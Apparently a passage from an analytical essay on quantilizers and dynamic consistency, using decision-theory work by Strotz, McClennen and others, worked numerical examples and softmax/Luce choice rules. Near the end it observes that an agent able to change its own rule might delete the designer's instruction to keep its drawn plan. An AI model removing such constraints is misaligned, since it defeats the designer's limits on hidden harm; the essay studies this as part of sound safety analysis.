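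The opponent does the most damage by putting the whole cost on the plan whose probability the agent has raised most. The expected cost then equals the agent's amplification. The agent should therefore choose the odds with the highest *guaranteed value*,

$$V(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a)-\eta\,\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

A quantilizer has the highest expected utility for any given amplification, by Taylor's optimality result. So some quantilizer solves the game, and the cost rate determines its $q$.

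In the earlier example of twenty A and B plans, four of them good, the original cut at $q=0.2$ is the best choice at a cost rate of 0.5. It guarantees a value of $10.75-0.5\times 5=8.25$. Keeping only the best three plans would guarantee 7.67, and adding a worthless fifth plan would guarantee 6.6. Any cost rate between 0.15 and 2.15 leads to the same four plans.

The opponent should choose costs that make the four good plans equally attractive, because otherwise the agent could do better by favouring one of them. If each plan is worth $v$ after its cost, then its cost is $(u-v)/0.5$. The base probabilities are all 1/20, so the costs can add up to 20. This gives $2(43-4v)=20$, so $v=8.25$.

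| Plan | Utility | Worst cost | Utility minus 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, worth 12 | 12 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| A, worth 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 8.25 |
| A, worth 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 8.25 |
| B, worth 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 8.25 |
| Each worthless plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent draws the A plan worth 10 and takes action A. The plan worth 12 is still available and scores two points more, but its cost is four units higher, which cancels the difference. With these costs, the agent gains nothing by switching plans.

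The agent also gains nothing by keeping the plan, because all three good A plans are worth 8.25. The case for keeping to the draw rests on the agent's overall odds. A disposition to switch to better-scoring plans changes those odds from the start, and the opponent can choose different costs to exploit them. An agent that redraws with $q=0.2$ after its first action has a guaranteed value of only $9.875-0.5\times 7.5=6.125$. The redraw undoes some of what the first draw achieved, as the mother's second toss does.

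### Preferring the draw to every plan in it

Choosing any one of the twenty plans with certainty means an amplification of 20. At a cost rate of 0.5, the four good plans therefore have guaranteed values of 2, 1, 0 and 0, compared with 8.25 for the lottery. Like the mother, the quantilizer ranks the lottery above each of its possible outcomes.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) point out in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that this is more awkward for someone who prefers one possible result to the other. She may prefer the toss to both results, but after the toss she would never willingly carry out the worse one. The quantilizer has this problem with its plans worth 11 and 10. If it drew a plan and then judged it as a certainty, with all twenty plans still available, the plan would score at most 2 against 8.25 for a new draw, so it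 would keep drawing and never act.

Dekel and colleagues compare three ways of relating a person's preferences after a draw to those before it. In a model based on work by Karni and Safra, her preferences are the same at both times. She can then count on carrying out the result only if she never prefers a mixture to all of its parts. She could restrict herself to lotteries whose results she would carry out, but a quantilizer that did this could only choose the plan worth 12 outright, which has a guaranteed value of 2. A model based on Segal's work uses the later preferences to value the lottery. A lottery is then never worth more than its best outcome, so the agent has no reason to draw.

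In the model based on Machina's work, the agent uses its earlier preferences to judge a switch after the draw, as if it had moved the drawn plan's whole probability to the other plan at the beginning. If the quantilizer draws the A plan worth 10 and considers switching to the plan worth 12, it evaluates a lottery that gives the plan worth 12 a probability of 1/2 and the two remaining plans 1/4 each. The switch raises expected utility from 10.75 to 11.25 but doubles the amplification to 10. The guaranteed value therefore falls from 8.25 to 6.25, which under this model gives the agent a reason to keep the plan it drew.

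Dekel and colleagues explain that the disadvantage of Machina's approach is its conflict with *backward induction*, the usual method of solving a game from its last moves. Backward induction treats the rest of the game as a separate problem, but an agent that follows Machina also has to know what it could have drawn earlier. A quantilizer can store this information as a single number, the remaining fraction.

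None of this requires the agent to enjoy gambling. Dekel and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who hoped for a theory that allowed for "a specific utility or disutility of gambling". Someone who enjoyed the toss itself would have a good reason to toss again. The mother and the quantilizer value the odds the toss gives them, and another toss may ruin those odds.

### When the cost can change after each step

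So far the opponent has chosen the costs only once. Suppose it can choose them again after seeing the agent take action A, as long as the expected cost under the base distribution over the ten open plans is at most 1. The new costs can then total as much as 10. Carrying out the plan worth 12 for certain now guarantees only $12-0.5\times 10=7$, while a new draw from the three good A plans guarantees $11-0.5\times 10/3\approx 9.33$. The agent has a reason to draw again, as Benjamin said his mother had.

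In this case the new draw does no damage, because it gives the three plans the same conditional odds as before. At a cost rate of 0.2, however, the new draw does damage. The agent still begins with the four good plans, which guarantee 9.75. But after A, the best two plans guarantee 10.5 and the best three guarantee only 10.33, so the agent drops the plan worth 10.

The new costs matter because the opponent's allowance resets to an average of 1 per plan. At a rate of 0.5, the original worst costs put 16.5 of the 20 units on A plans and 3.5 on B plans, an average of 1.65 per A plan and 0.35 per B plan. The reset therefore makes the opponent weaker after A and stronger after B than it was at first. If the agent kept the original average of 1.65 after A, the three good plans would again guarantee 8.25.

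Whether an agent should expect new costs depends on where the costs come from. If the harm would come from a bug in software that a plan relies on, the bug was there before the draw and doesn't move when the agent acts. A rival who watches the agent's first steps, however, can set new traps in response. But even such a rival wouldn't justify a redraw with fixed $q$. In the example, keeping the best two plans after A makes sense at a cost rate between 0.1 and 0.3. After B, giving half the probability to worthless plans makes sense only at a rate of exactly 1, where the agent doesn't care how much probability those plans get.

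### Ambiguity aversion and separate allowances

An agent that prepares for the worst cost is *ambiguity averse*: it prefers known chances to unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, with a known chance of 1/3, than on black, whose chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. But they would also rather bet on "black or green", with a known chance of 2/3, than on "red or green".

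Bradley and Stefánsson consider what happens if someone learns, before she has to choose, that the ball isn't green. Both choices are now between red and black, so she can't keep both of her original preferences if she looks only at the outcomes that are still possible. "Black or green" was a safe bet because any shortage of black balls meant more green ones, but the extra green balls can't help her once green is ruled out.

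The quantilizer's lottery gives the agent similar protection. The opponent has one allowance for all twenty plans, so using more of it on A plans leaves less for B plans. Once the agent has taken action A, the good B plan no longer protects it. If the agent then considers the worst case among the A plans alone, it may prefer different odds.

The person with the urn, however, has learned something about the ball. Bradley and Stefánsson think she should not ignore it by sticking to her plan, so they would have her foresee the news and choose her plan accordingly. The quantilizer has learned only which action it took, which is no evidence about where the harm lies. The argument for revising a plan after news therefore fits the courier at the closed bridge much better than it fits the agent that has just taken action A.

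Economists can also keep ambiguity-averse agents consistent by restricting their beliefs. In 2003 Epstein and Schneider proposed a condition called *rectangularity*, for agents that judge each option by the worst belief in a set. The set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's belief about the first piece of news with any members' beliefs about what follows each possible piece of news. An agent with a rectangular set has no reason to revise its plan if it updates each belief in the usual way. Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2013) offers a justification in principle for such restrictions.

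The set of possible beliefs about Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular. One belief in the set is that there are no green balls. Another is that there are no black balls, so any ball that isn't green must be red. Combining the first belief's probability of green with the second belief's probabilities for a ball that isn't green makes red certain, although only a third of the balls are red.

The set of possible costs for the quantilizer fails in a similar way. The opponent can choose an average cost of 2 over the A plans and 0 over the B plans, or the reverse. It can't choose an average of 2 over both, because the overall average would then be 2 instead of 1.

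A designer could make the set rectangular by giving the opponent separate allowances after A and after B, each averaging at most 1. At a cost rate of 0.5, A then guarantees 9.33 and B guarantees 5. Mixing A and B no longer adds any protection, so the agent always takes A and then draws from the three good A plans. It has no reason to change these odds later, but they give it an amplification of 6.67. Under the original single allowance, they guarantee 7.67, compared with 8.25 for the quantilizer. With separate allowances at every step of a longer task, the agent would randomize only its last action and choose all the others as a maximizer would.

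### Fixing the cost rate instead of the fraction

A designer might instead fix the cost rate and let the agent work out a new $q$ at each step. This seems reasonable, since a unit of unseen cost is presumably as bad halfway through a task as at the beginning. It works in the twenty-plan example at a rate of 0.5, or any other rate between 0.3 and 1, where solving the game again gives the three good plans after A and the one good plan after B.

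It works because there are large gaps between the utilities. When every plan that the agent draws is worth $v$ after its cost, the cost of each plan above $v$ is $(u(a)-v)/\eta$. Setting the expected cost under the base distribution to 1 gives

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\max\bigl(u(a)-v,\,0\bigr)=\eta.$$

The agent draws from the plans with utilities above $v$, so $v$ is both its guaranteed value and its threshold. After an action, the agent solves the same equation for only the plans that are still open, and $v$ usually changes. In the example, $v$ rises from 8.25 to 9.33 after A, or falls from 8.25 to 5 after B. No open plan has a utility between the old and new values, so the agent still draws from the same open plans.

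Without these gaps, the odds can change. Suppose the ten A plans are worth 11 to 20, the ten B plans 1 to 10, and the cost rate is 0.35. The plans are again equally likely under the base distribution. The guaranteed values of the best few plans are as follows.

| Plans the agent draws from | Guaranteed value at the start | Guaranteed value after A |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and 20 | 16.00 | 17.75 |
| 18 to 20 | 16.67 | **17.83** |
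| 17 to 20 | **16.75** | 17.63 |
| 16 to 20 | 16.60 | 17.30 |

At the start, the agent does best to randomize among the plans worth 17 to 20, all of which begin with A. If it solves the game again after taking A, it drops the plan worth 17, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

A human would take action A half of the time, so by taking it for certain the agent has already doubled the probability of every plan it can still complete. When it starts again after A, it counts only the amplification from that point on, so the penalty for concentrating on a few plans appears half as large. To keep the original odds, it would have to double the penalty rate to 0.7. A fixed rate therefore needs the same kind of correction as a fixed $q$.

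Solving again at the fixed rate does less damage here than redrawing with $q=0.2$. At the fixed rate of 0.35, the amplification rises from 5 to 6.67 and the guaranteed value, measured from the start, falls from 16.75 to 16.67. A redraw with $q=0.2$ would keep only the plans worth 19 and 20, which raises the amplification to 10 and lowers the guaranteed value to 16.

### Fairness and insurance

The mother tosses a coin to be fair to her children, so Benjamin can complain if he never had a chance, and Abigail can complain if her mother ignores the result. The quantilizer draws its plan as a form of insurance, much as an investor buys shares in several companies because any one of them might fail. Plans have no claim to fair treatment, so it is not unfair to carry out the plan worth 12 instead of the plan worth 10.

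*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related distinction in defending preferences that violate expected utility theory. An agent may value uncertain prospects for their own sake, or only for the outcomes they could lead to. The mother wants the chances themselves to be equal, whereas a quantilizer's designer cares about the odds only because they limit the expected harm.

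So the designer can't simply borrow the mother's answer to Benjamin, because she should respect the toss even if she knows everything about the treat and both children. The agent draws at random to insure against hidden harm, and that reason can disappear. If reliable tests showed that the plan worth 12 had no hidden harm, an agent that had drawn the plan worth 10 could switch without defeating the purpose of the draw. But taking action A doesn't provide such evidence, and neither does the higher score of the plan worth 12, which the agent already knew when it chose to draw at random.

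## Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents compared

Economists first studied abandoned plans in the context of saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time by choosing the plan that looks best today. The consumer gives less weight to pleasures further from the present, so the weights shift forward as time passes. Suppose the consumer gives this year a weight of 1 and every later year 1/2. Next year and the year after then look equally important. Once next year arrives, it counts for twice as much as the year after, so the consumer changes the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

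Strotz showed that a consumer who keeps reconsidering will confirm the original plan only if each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Other consumers may fail to notice the problem and keep breaking their plans. Strotz called them spendthrifts, and they are the original naive agents. Those who do notice can *precommit*, by closing off later choices or attaching a penalty to them, or use *consistent planning*, by choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

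The economist Peter Hammond later called consistent planning "sophisticated" choice. Lotito describes Hammond's 1976 example of someone considering an addictive drug. This person would most like to take the drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and least wants to become an addict. But anyone who starts will then prefer to continue. The naive agent plans to stop but becomes an addict. The sophisticated agent foresees this and never starts. The resolute agent starts and then stops as planned, which is the best outcome by the person's original preferences.

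### The same problem without changing tastes

Hammond's example is an addict whose wants change, while the philosopher Edward McClennen compared naive, sophisticated and resolute agents in cases where only the risks change. Shefrin (2025) counts both procrastination and dropping a plan about risks as dynamic inconsistency.

Lotito uses one of McClennen's examples, with preferences that Kahneman and Tversky studied in 1979. Someone prefers \$2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of \$2,500, but also prefers a 33% chance of \$2,500 to a 34% chance of \$2,400. An expected-utility maximizer could not have both preferences, because the second pair of chances is the first pair multiplied by 0.34.

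The person can now choose between two gambles. The first pays nothing 66% of the time and otherwise offers a choice between the certain \$2,400 and the 33/34 chance of \$2,500. The second is a simple lottery with a 34% chance of \$2,401 and a 66% chance of \$1.

- The naive agent enters the gamble and plans to try for the \$2,500, but takes the certain \$2,400 if the choice comes up. This amounts to a 34% chance of \$2,400, which is a dollar worse than the simple lottery whether the agent wins or loses.
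- The sophisticated agent foresees the switch and takes the simple lottery.
- The resolute agent enters the gamble and tries for the \$2,500, which is the plan that all three liked best at the start.

McClennen explained the differences by listing conditions that a rational agent might be expected to meet. These include dynamic consistency and choosing the same plan whether the agent acts step by step or hands the whole plan to a machine at the start. Another is *separability*, which requires an agent partway through a problem to choose as if the rest were a new problem. An agent with the preferences above can't meet them all. The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency, the sophisticated agent chooses differently when acting step by step than when handing its plan to a machine, and the resolute agent gives up separability.

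A quantilizer faces the same conflict. If it could hand its plan to a machine to carry out, it would draw that plan from the best fraction $q$ of complete plans. Separability requires it to select a new top fraction from the available continuations after its first action, and this selection may exclude the rest of the plan it drew.

### Five agents choosing among the twenty plans

In the example with four good plans, three beginning with A and one with B, the resolute agent draws one of the four and carries it out. The naive agent also draws one of the four, but it makes a second cut at 0.2 after its first action.

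The sophisticated agent works backwards from the second cut and values A at 11.5 and B at 5, so it takes A for certain.

The agent would choose A first under any of three standards. If it maximizes expected utility, it chooses A because A's is higher. A quantile cut at 0.2 on the first action also selects only A, because A has probability 0.5 under the base distribution and so more than fills the best fifth. The third standard is to maximize guaranteed value, which is expected utility minus the cost rate times amplification. At a cost rate of 0.5, moving one percentage point of probability from A to B would reduce the amplification penalty by at most 0.05 but reduce expected utility by 0.065.

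The table compares these agents with one that imitates the base distribution and one that always takes the best plan.

| Agent | Expected utility | Amplification | Guaranteed value at cost rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.15 | 1 | 1.65 |
| Resolute | 10.75 | 5 | 8.25 |
| Naive | 9.875 | 7.5 | 6.125 |
| Sophisticated | 11.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Maximizer | 12 | 20 | 2 |

Foresight does not solve the problem, even though the sophisticated agent has higher expected utility than both the naive and the resolute agent. It gains only 0.75 over the resolute agent, and its amplification is twice as high. At a cost rate of 0.5, the extra amplification adds 2.5 to the cost. The trade would be worthwhile only at a cost rate below 0.15, and a designer who believed the rate was that low would not have chosen $q=0.2$.

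The sophisticated agent completes the plans worth 12 and 11 each half the time. A resolute agent with $q=0.1$ would do the same, so the agent behaves as if its fraction were one tenth, even though the designer set it at one fifth. If the plan worth 12 carried an unseen harm of 20, the expected harm would be 10 for this agent, compared with 5 for the resolute agent with $q=0.2$ and 7.5 for the naive one.

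The agent's standard also determines whether it would want to precommit. If it cares about guaranteed value, it should be willing to give up as much as 1.75 in utility, the difference between 8.25 and 6.5, to prevent the second cut. If it cares only about expected utility, it should welcome the second cut, which raises its expected utility by 0.75 over the original draw.

### What foresight does and doesn't fix

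The sophisticated agent correctly predicts its own behaviour. It expects to take A and then cut again at 0.2, and it does. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra called this agreement between plan and action *behavioural consistency*. In their model, as Lotito explains, a decision maker is a collection of agents, one at each point of decision, who play a game against one another. Each chooses its best action given what the later ones will do. Strotz similarly compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which, each year, the eldest shares out the income from an estate and then dies.

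In the twenty-plan example, one agent chooses between A and B, and another makes the second cut. The first agent can't change the second cut, so it treats the values of 11.5 and 5 as given. Karni and Safra considered it self-deceiving to adopt a plan knowing that one would later prefer to break it. By that standard, the quantilizer deceives itself if it draws the A plan worth 10 and expects to carry it out after another cut.

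Writers disagree about whether to call such an agent dynamically consistent. Lotito, following McClennen, calls it consistent because it carries out the plan it adopts. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, disagrees because the agent gives up the plan it would have chosen if it could have made all its choices at the start. She regards behavioural consistency as a weaker condition and consistent planning as a second-best procedure.

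Her distinction matters for a quantilizer because the quantilizer's guarantee applies to the original lottery. The proof of the $1/q$ bound requires each complete plan to have at most five times its base probability. By taking A for certain, the sophisticated agent doubles the probability of every A plan, and the second cut then multiplies the probability of the best ones by five, for a total of ten times their base probability. Foreseeing the second factor doesn't reduce it. The agent could respond by being less selective about its first action, but as long as it ranks first actions by their expected results, foresight makes it more selective.

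Foresight doesn't reliably raise even expected utility. Suppose the A plan worth 12 and the B plan worth 10 are swapped, so that the good plans are worth 11, 10 and 10 after A and 12 after B. The original draw still has an expected utility of 10.75 and an amplification of 5. A second cut now averages 10.5 after A and 6 after B, so a sophisticated agent that chooses its first action by expected utility always takes A and never completes the best plan. Its expected utility is only 10.5, and its amplification is 10. At a cost rate of 0.5, its guaranteed value is 5.5, slightly below the naive agent's 5.625. If it chose its first action by guaranteed value instead, it would take A and B equally often, but its guaranteed value would still be only 5.75, compared with 8.25 for the resolute agent.

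Economists found similar results for people. According to Lotito, Grout showed in 1982 that naive choice can do better than sophisticated choice when tastes change. Dardanoni extended this in 1990 to choices under risk with unchanging preferences. In one of Dardanoni's cases, the agents at different decision points could all accept the naive outcome over the sophisticated one, and at least one of them would be better off.

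### The case for keeping to the draw

McClennen's case for resoluteness starts from the fact that a resolute agent does better by its own original standard. The sophisticated agent in his gambling example settles for a lottery that it likes less than the plan it rejected. The sophisticated quantilizer likewise has a guaranteed value of 6.5 when it could have had 8.25, only because it won't keep to a draw that it is physically able to carry out.

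This shows that resoluteness is valuable to the agent at the start, but a critic can accept the figures and still ask why the agent should care about them later. McClennen therefore also argued, according to Etchart-Vincent, that resoluteness is feasible when the earlier and later selves can both expect to benefit from it. They then have a reason to cooperate, which should be easier for them than for two people because they share a mind and can't bluff each other.

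Whether a quantilizer's later self benefits from keeping the original odds depends on how it judges its options. Suppose it looks only at the plans still open and calculates a new guaranteed value at a cost rate of 0.5. After A, the original odds guarantee 9.33 and a cut at 0.2 guarantees 9. After B, the figures are 5 and 2.5. The later self does better with the original odds in both cases. But it doesn't need McClennen's argument to keep them, because an agent that judged its options this way wouldn't want to cut at 0.2.

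At a cost rate of 0.2, there is a real conflict. The agent starts with all four good plans, but when it recalculates after A, it drops the plan worth 10. After B, it keeps the one good plan in any case. The results below are for agents that make their second choice with this calculation instead of a fixed fraction.

| Agent | Probability of A | Expected utility | Amplification | Guaranteed value at cost rate 0.2 |
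|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 3/4 | 10.75 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Sophisticated | 2/3 | 11 | 6.67 | 9.67 |
| Naive | 3/4 | 11.125 | 7.5 | 9.625 |

The sophisticated agent knows that it will drop the A plan worth 10, so from the start it draws from the other three plans with equal probability. The resolute agent does better by 0.08, measured from the beginning. But resoluteness leaves the later self after A worse off, with a guaranteed value of 10.33 instead of 10.5, and makes no difference to the later self after B. Resoluteness therefore lacks the mutual benefit that McClennen relied on, and the only argument left for it is that the agent follows its original standard.

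The choice of agent matters much less here than with a fixed fraction. In the first table, the sophisticated agent falls 1.75 short of the resolute one, mostly because it makes the second cut at 0.2 regardless of what the first action has used up.

### Why follow a draw the agent would not make now?

Strotz stated the main objection to resoluteness before anyone had proposed it. He argued that it isn't rational to follow an old consumption plan just because it was once the best, if it no longer is. Suppose a quantilizer has drawn the A plan worth 10 and taken action A. The plan worth 12 is still open, and if the agent quantilized again at 0.2, it would never choose the plan worth 10. If it carries out that plan anyway, it seems to be doing so only because of an earlier random draw.

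For Strotz's consumer, the later standard is a real preference. Strotz describes a person on a later day as a different person, whose weights have moved forward in time. A quantilizer that redraws with a fixed $q$ has no such new preference, because its utilities and its doubts about them are unchanged. The designer chose one fifth as the right fraction of all twenty plans, and nothing about the ten A plans makes one fifth the right fraction of those. The objection assumes that the second cut reflects what the agent now has reason to do, but with a fixed fraction, the cut may reflect only the reuse of the same number.

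The objection also applies to a stronger commitment than the guarantee needs. The agent could forget which plan it drew and draw again at the remaining fraction without changing its odds. So it needs only a reason to keep the original odds, not a special reason to carry out the plan worth 10. Its uncertainty about unseen costs gives it that reason, and taking action A did nothing to reduce that uncertainty.

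This reply is weaker when the agent has a well-founded later standard, such as the unchanged cost rate of 0.2 in the second table. A unit of unseen cost may well be as bad after A as it was before. The agent then has to decide whether to count the amplification its first action has already produced. Machina would count it, because he thinks risks already borne still matter, but someone who accepts separability would not. The figures alone can't resolve this disagreement, because each side measures success from a different point in time.

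Another objection is that resoluteness may be impossible even if it would be useful. Etchart-Vincent cites Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will receive a large sum tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and they keep the money whether or not they drink. By the afternoon they will have no reason to drink, and since they know this tonight, they may be unable to form the intention.

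In the toxin puzzle, drinking the toxin achieves nothing, because the agent has already earned the money by intending to drink it. The quantilizer's guarantee, however, depends on which plans it completes. If it switches from the plan worth 10 to the plan worth 12 whenever it can, it completes the plan worth 12 more often, and any harm hidden in that plan happens more often too.

Etchart-Vincent also discusses the philosopher Jon Elster, who doubted that people can become resolute by trying, any more than they can fall asleep by deciding to. She finds this too pessimistic and gives two replies. The psychologist George Ainslie argued that people make private rules that hold only if they are never broken. Each temptation puts the whole rule at risk, so the person has more to lose than the immediate choice suggests. Vergnaud similarly argued that each self sets an example for later selves, which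 have little reason to make an effort if the earlier ones did not.

These replies explain how a person might be resolute, but many people aren't. Etchart-Vincent reports that the few experiments available in 2002 found that people were systematically dynamically inconsistent. She concludes that resoluteness is the better standard of rationality, but that sophistication may fit human psychology better. Hey and Lotito later found a substantial number of resolute subjects.

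### When a designer fixes the rule

The psychological objections have little force against a designed agent, because a programmer can have it store its draw and carry it out without willpower or a record of past successes. Ainslie's concern about precedents applies more literally to such an agent, since a program that switches plans in one run will switch in every run with the same inputs. The designer is therefore choosing the odds for all of those runs.

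But someone might object that such an agent isn't resolute. Etchart-Vincent discusses Elster's reading of the story of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A resolute Ulysses would listen and then leave without the rope. She therefore distinguishes commitment, which relies on strength of will, from precommitment, which relies on outside help. A quantilizer that can't redraw is more like Ulysses tied to the mast.

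This distinction hardly matters to the designer, who chooses the rule before the agent's first action, when only the original standard applies. Strotz thought it rational to precommit in this position and called precommitment the preferred strategy when there is no uncertainty, but he denied that anyone should obey an old plan merely because it was once the best. Defenders and critics of resoluteness can therefore agree about which program to write, even though they disagree about what an agent should do if it is free to reconsider.

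That disagreement matters in practice again if the agent can change its own rule. After taking A, an agent that accepts separability may judge that its instruction to keep the drawn plan no longer serves a purpose, and remove it. The designer's good reason for writing the instruction would prevent this only if the agent also treated it as a reason to keep the instruction. Fixing the rule in advance therefore avoids the objection only while the agent leaves the rule in place.

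Precommitment also makes it harder to respond to news. Strotz thought people don't precommit more often mainly because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open. In the earlier courier example, an agent that keeps to its drawn policy when the bridge is shut often takes a worthless detour. But resoluteness doesn't require keeping to the policy after such news, since dynamic consistency, as Lotito defines it, concerns changes of plan in the absence of new information. A designer could let the courier reconsider when the bridge is shut and still prevent the quantilizer from redrawing merely because it has taken action A.

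### Quantile objectives in reinforcement learning

The choice between the three kinds of agent also arises in reinforcement learning when a system is trained to maximize a quantile of its results, such as the median, instead of the average. This objective is not dynamically consistent, and in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and Weng list three possible responses. An agent can follow the best policy for the remaining task at every step, choose a policy at the start and never deviate, or choose a compromise policy at the start that does reasonably well by the standards of every later step. Gilbert and Weng call the compromise "sophisticated resolute choice", after work by Jaffray. It differs from Strotz's consistent planning, in which the agent treats its later choices as fixed and plans around them.

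Gilbert and Weng adopt resolute choice because choosing afresh at each step may lead to dominated results. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, adopt it for the same reason. Both papers leave the compromise for future work.

In one example, a quiz contestant wants the highest possible median prize and has a 70% chance of surviving the first round. Survivors can take a prize of 5 or accept a 60% chance of winning 10. At the start, planning to take the 5 gives a median of 5, while planning to gamble gives a median of 0, because the contestant would win the 10 only 42% of the time. Once the contestant has survived, the gamble has a median of 10. A contestant who chooses again at that point will therefore gamble, which lowers the median prize, measured from the start, to 0. If someone offered a prize of 2 for not playing, a sophisticated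 contestant would foresee the gamble and take the 2, while a resolute one would play and keep to the original plan.

Gilbert and colleagues find the policy with the best quantile by searching for the highest target that the agent can reach often enough. For each proposed target, their algorithm finds the policy most likely to reach it. In the quiz, the contestant can reach a target of 10 at most 42% of the time, which is too low for a median, but can reach a target of 5 in 70% of cases. With the target fixed at 5, taking the certain prize is still the best choice after the first round, so the contestant isn't tempted to change plans. The policy depends on the current state and on what the agent has collected so far, but it doesn't need to be random.

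The solution resembles a quantilizer that keeps its original utility threshold for the second cut. A quantile maximizer differs from a quantilizer, though, because it looks for the policy whose results are best at a chosen quantile and has no base distribution to stay close to. In the twenty-plan example, each plan's utility is certain, so every quantile of the best plan's results is 12. An agent that maximized any quantile would therefore take that plan every time, with an amplification of 20.

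## Random choice rules that a redraw leaves unchanged

A quantilizer can keep its original odds by remembering the plan it drew, or the fraction of the open plans that met its first threshold. Some random choice rules need no memory. An agent that follows one of them can forget its draw, choose again by looking only at the plans still open, and still complete every plan with the same probability as before.

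### Luce's choice axiom

Call the set of plans that an agent chooses from its *menu*, and write $P_M(a)$ for the probability that its rule gives plan $a$ on the menu $M$. Suppose the agent's first action narrows the menu from $M$ to a smaller set $S$. Its original odds, conditional on having drawn a plan in $S$, are $P_M(a)/P_M(S)$, where $P_M(S)$ is the total probability of the plans in $S$. If it redraws, its odds are $P_S(a)$. A redraw therefore leaves the distribution over plans unchanged exactly when

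$$P_S(a)=\frac{P_M(a)}{P_M(S)}\quad\text{for every plan } a \text{ in } S.$$

A rule that meets this condition for every menu, and for every smaller menu within it, satisfies *Luce's choice axiom*. Decision Science News traces the axiom to psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*.

The axiom determines the form of the rule. Let $X$ be the set of all plans, and suppose the agent gives every plan a positive probability when they are all on the menu. Call that probability the plan's weight, $w(a)=P_X(a)$. Setting $M=X$ in the axiom gives

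$$P_S(a)=\frac{w(a)}{\sum_{b\in S} w(b)}.$$

So the agent chooses in proportion to the same weights on every menu. Conversely, any fixed positive weights satisfy the axiom, because the total weight of $M$ cancels when we divide $P_M(a)$ by $P_M(S)$. The ratio of two plans' probabilities then doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, a property economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

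In any one task, the agent needs to satisfy the axiom only on the menus that its own actions can produce. A quantilizer could do this by using its initial probabilities as weights, with a weight of zero for every plan outside the cut. But it would have to store those weights, because it can't recompute them from the plans still open after its first action.

### The softmax rule

The *softmax rule* gives each plan the weight

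$$w(a)=p(a)\,e^{\beta u(a)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number. The inverse of $\beta$ is the *temperature*. At a high temperature the agent stays close to the base distribution, and at a low one it nearly always takes the best plan. Economists know the rule as the logit model, and Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2018), in *On path independent stochastic choice*, describe it as the workhorse of demand estimation.

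In the twenty-plan example with four good plans, the base probabilities are equal and cancel. If we set $e^\beta=2$, each plan's weight is 2 to the power of its utility, so one more unit of utility doubles a plan's probability relative to the others. The weights add up to 7,175 for the A plans and 1,033 for the B plans, for a total of 8,208.

| Plan | Weight | Probability at the start | Probability in a redraw after its first action |
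|---|---|---|---|
| A, worth 12 | 4,096 | 0.499 | 0.571 |
| A, worth 11 | 2,048 | 0.250 | 0.285 |
| A, worth 10 | 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| B, worth 10 | 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.991 |
| Each worthless plan | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 after A, 0.001 after B |

An agent that redraws completes the plan worth 12 if it first takes A and then draws that plan. The probability is

$$\frac{7175}{8208}\times\frac{4096}{7175}=\frac{4096}{8208}\approx 0.499,$$

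the same as before. In a longer task, every further redraw adds another total that cancels, so any number of redraws leaves the probability at 0.499. Redrawing alone doesn't push this agent toward always taking the best plan.

The agent completes the plan it first drew only about half of the time, but it is as likely to switch to any given plan as away from it, so redrawing doesn't change the overall probability of each plan.

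An agent that chooses one action at a time, instead of drawing a complete plan, has to weight each action by the sum of the weights of the plans that begin with it. If it instead treated each action as a single plan worth the average utility it expects afterwards, which is 11.42 for A and 9.91 for B, it would take A with probability 0.739. Drawing a complete plan would lead it to take A with probability 0.874.

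### Why the quantilizer fails

No fixed weights can reproduce the quantilizer's choices. With $q=0.2$, it is equally likely to draw the A plans worth 12 and 10 from the full menu. But when the menu contains only the A plans, it draws the plan worth 12 half the time and never draws the plan worth 10.

The cut depends on the menu because plans the agent would never choose still count toward the total. Removing them changes how many good plans fit into the best fifth.

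Luce's formula assumes that every weight is positive, so it cannot give an option zero probability. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, give the example of Alice, who likes wine better than beer and beer better than soda. She never drinks soda when she can have wine, but she sometimes chooses it over beer. Even if the formula allowed zero weights, soda would need a weight of zero for Alice never to choose it over wine, and then she could never choose it over beer either.

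Their solution is to keep fixed positive weights but to let the agent first narrow each menu $M$ to a shortlist $c(M)$:

$$P_M(a)=\frac{w(a)}{\sum_{b\in c(M)} w(b)}\ \text{ if } a\in c(M),\qquad P_M(a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A quantilizer has this form if its cut never splits a plan or a tie, with the base probabilities as the weights and the best fraction $q$ as the shortlist. When the cut splits a tie, the quantilizer does not fit even this more general form, because the relative likelihood of two plans can depend on what else is on the menu. The good B plan is nine times as likely as a worthless one on the menu of ten B plans, but it would be only seven times as likely on a menu with fourteen worthless plans.

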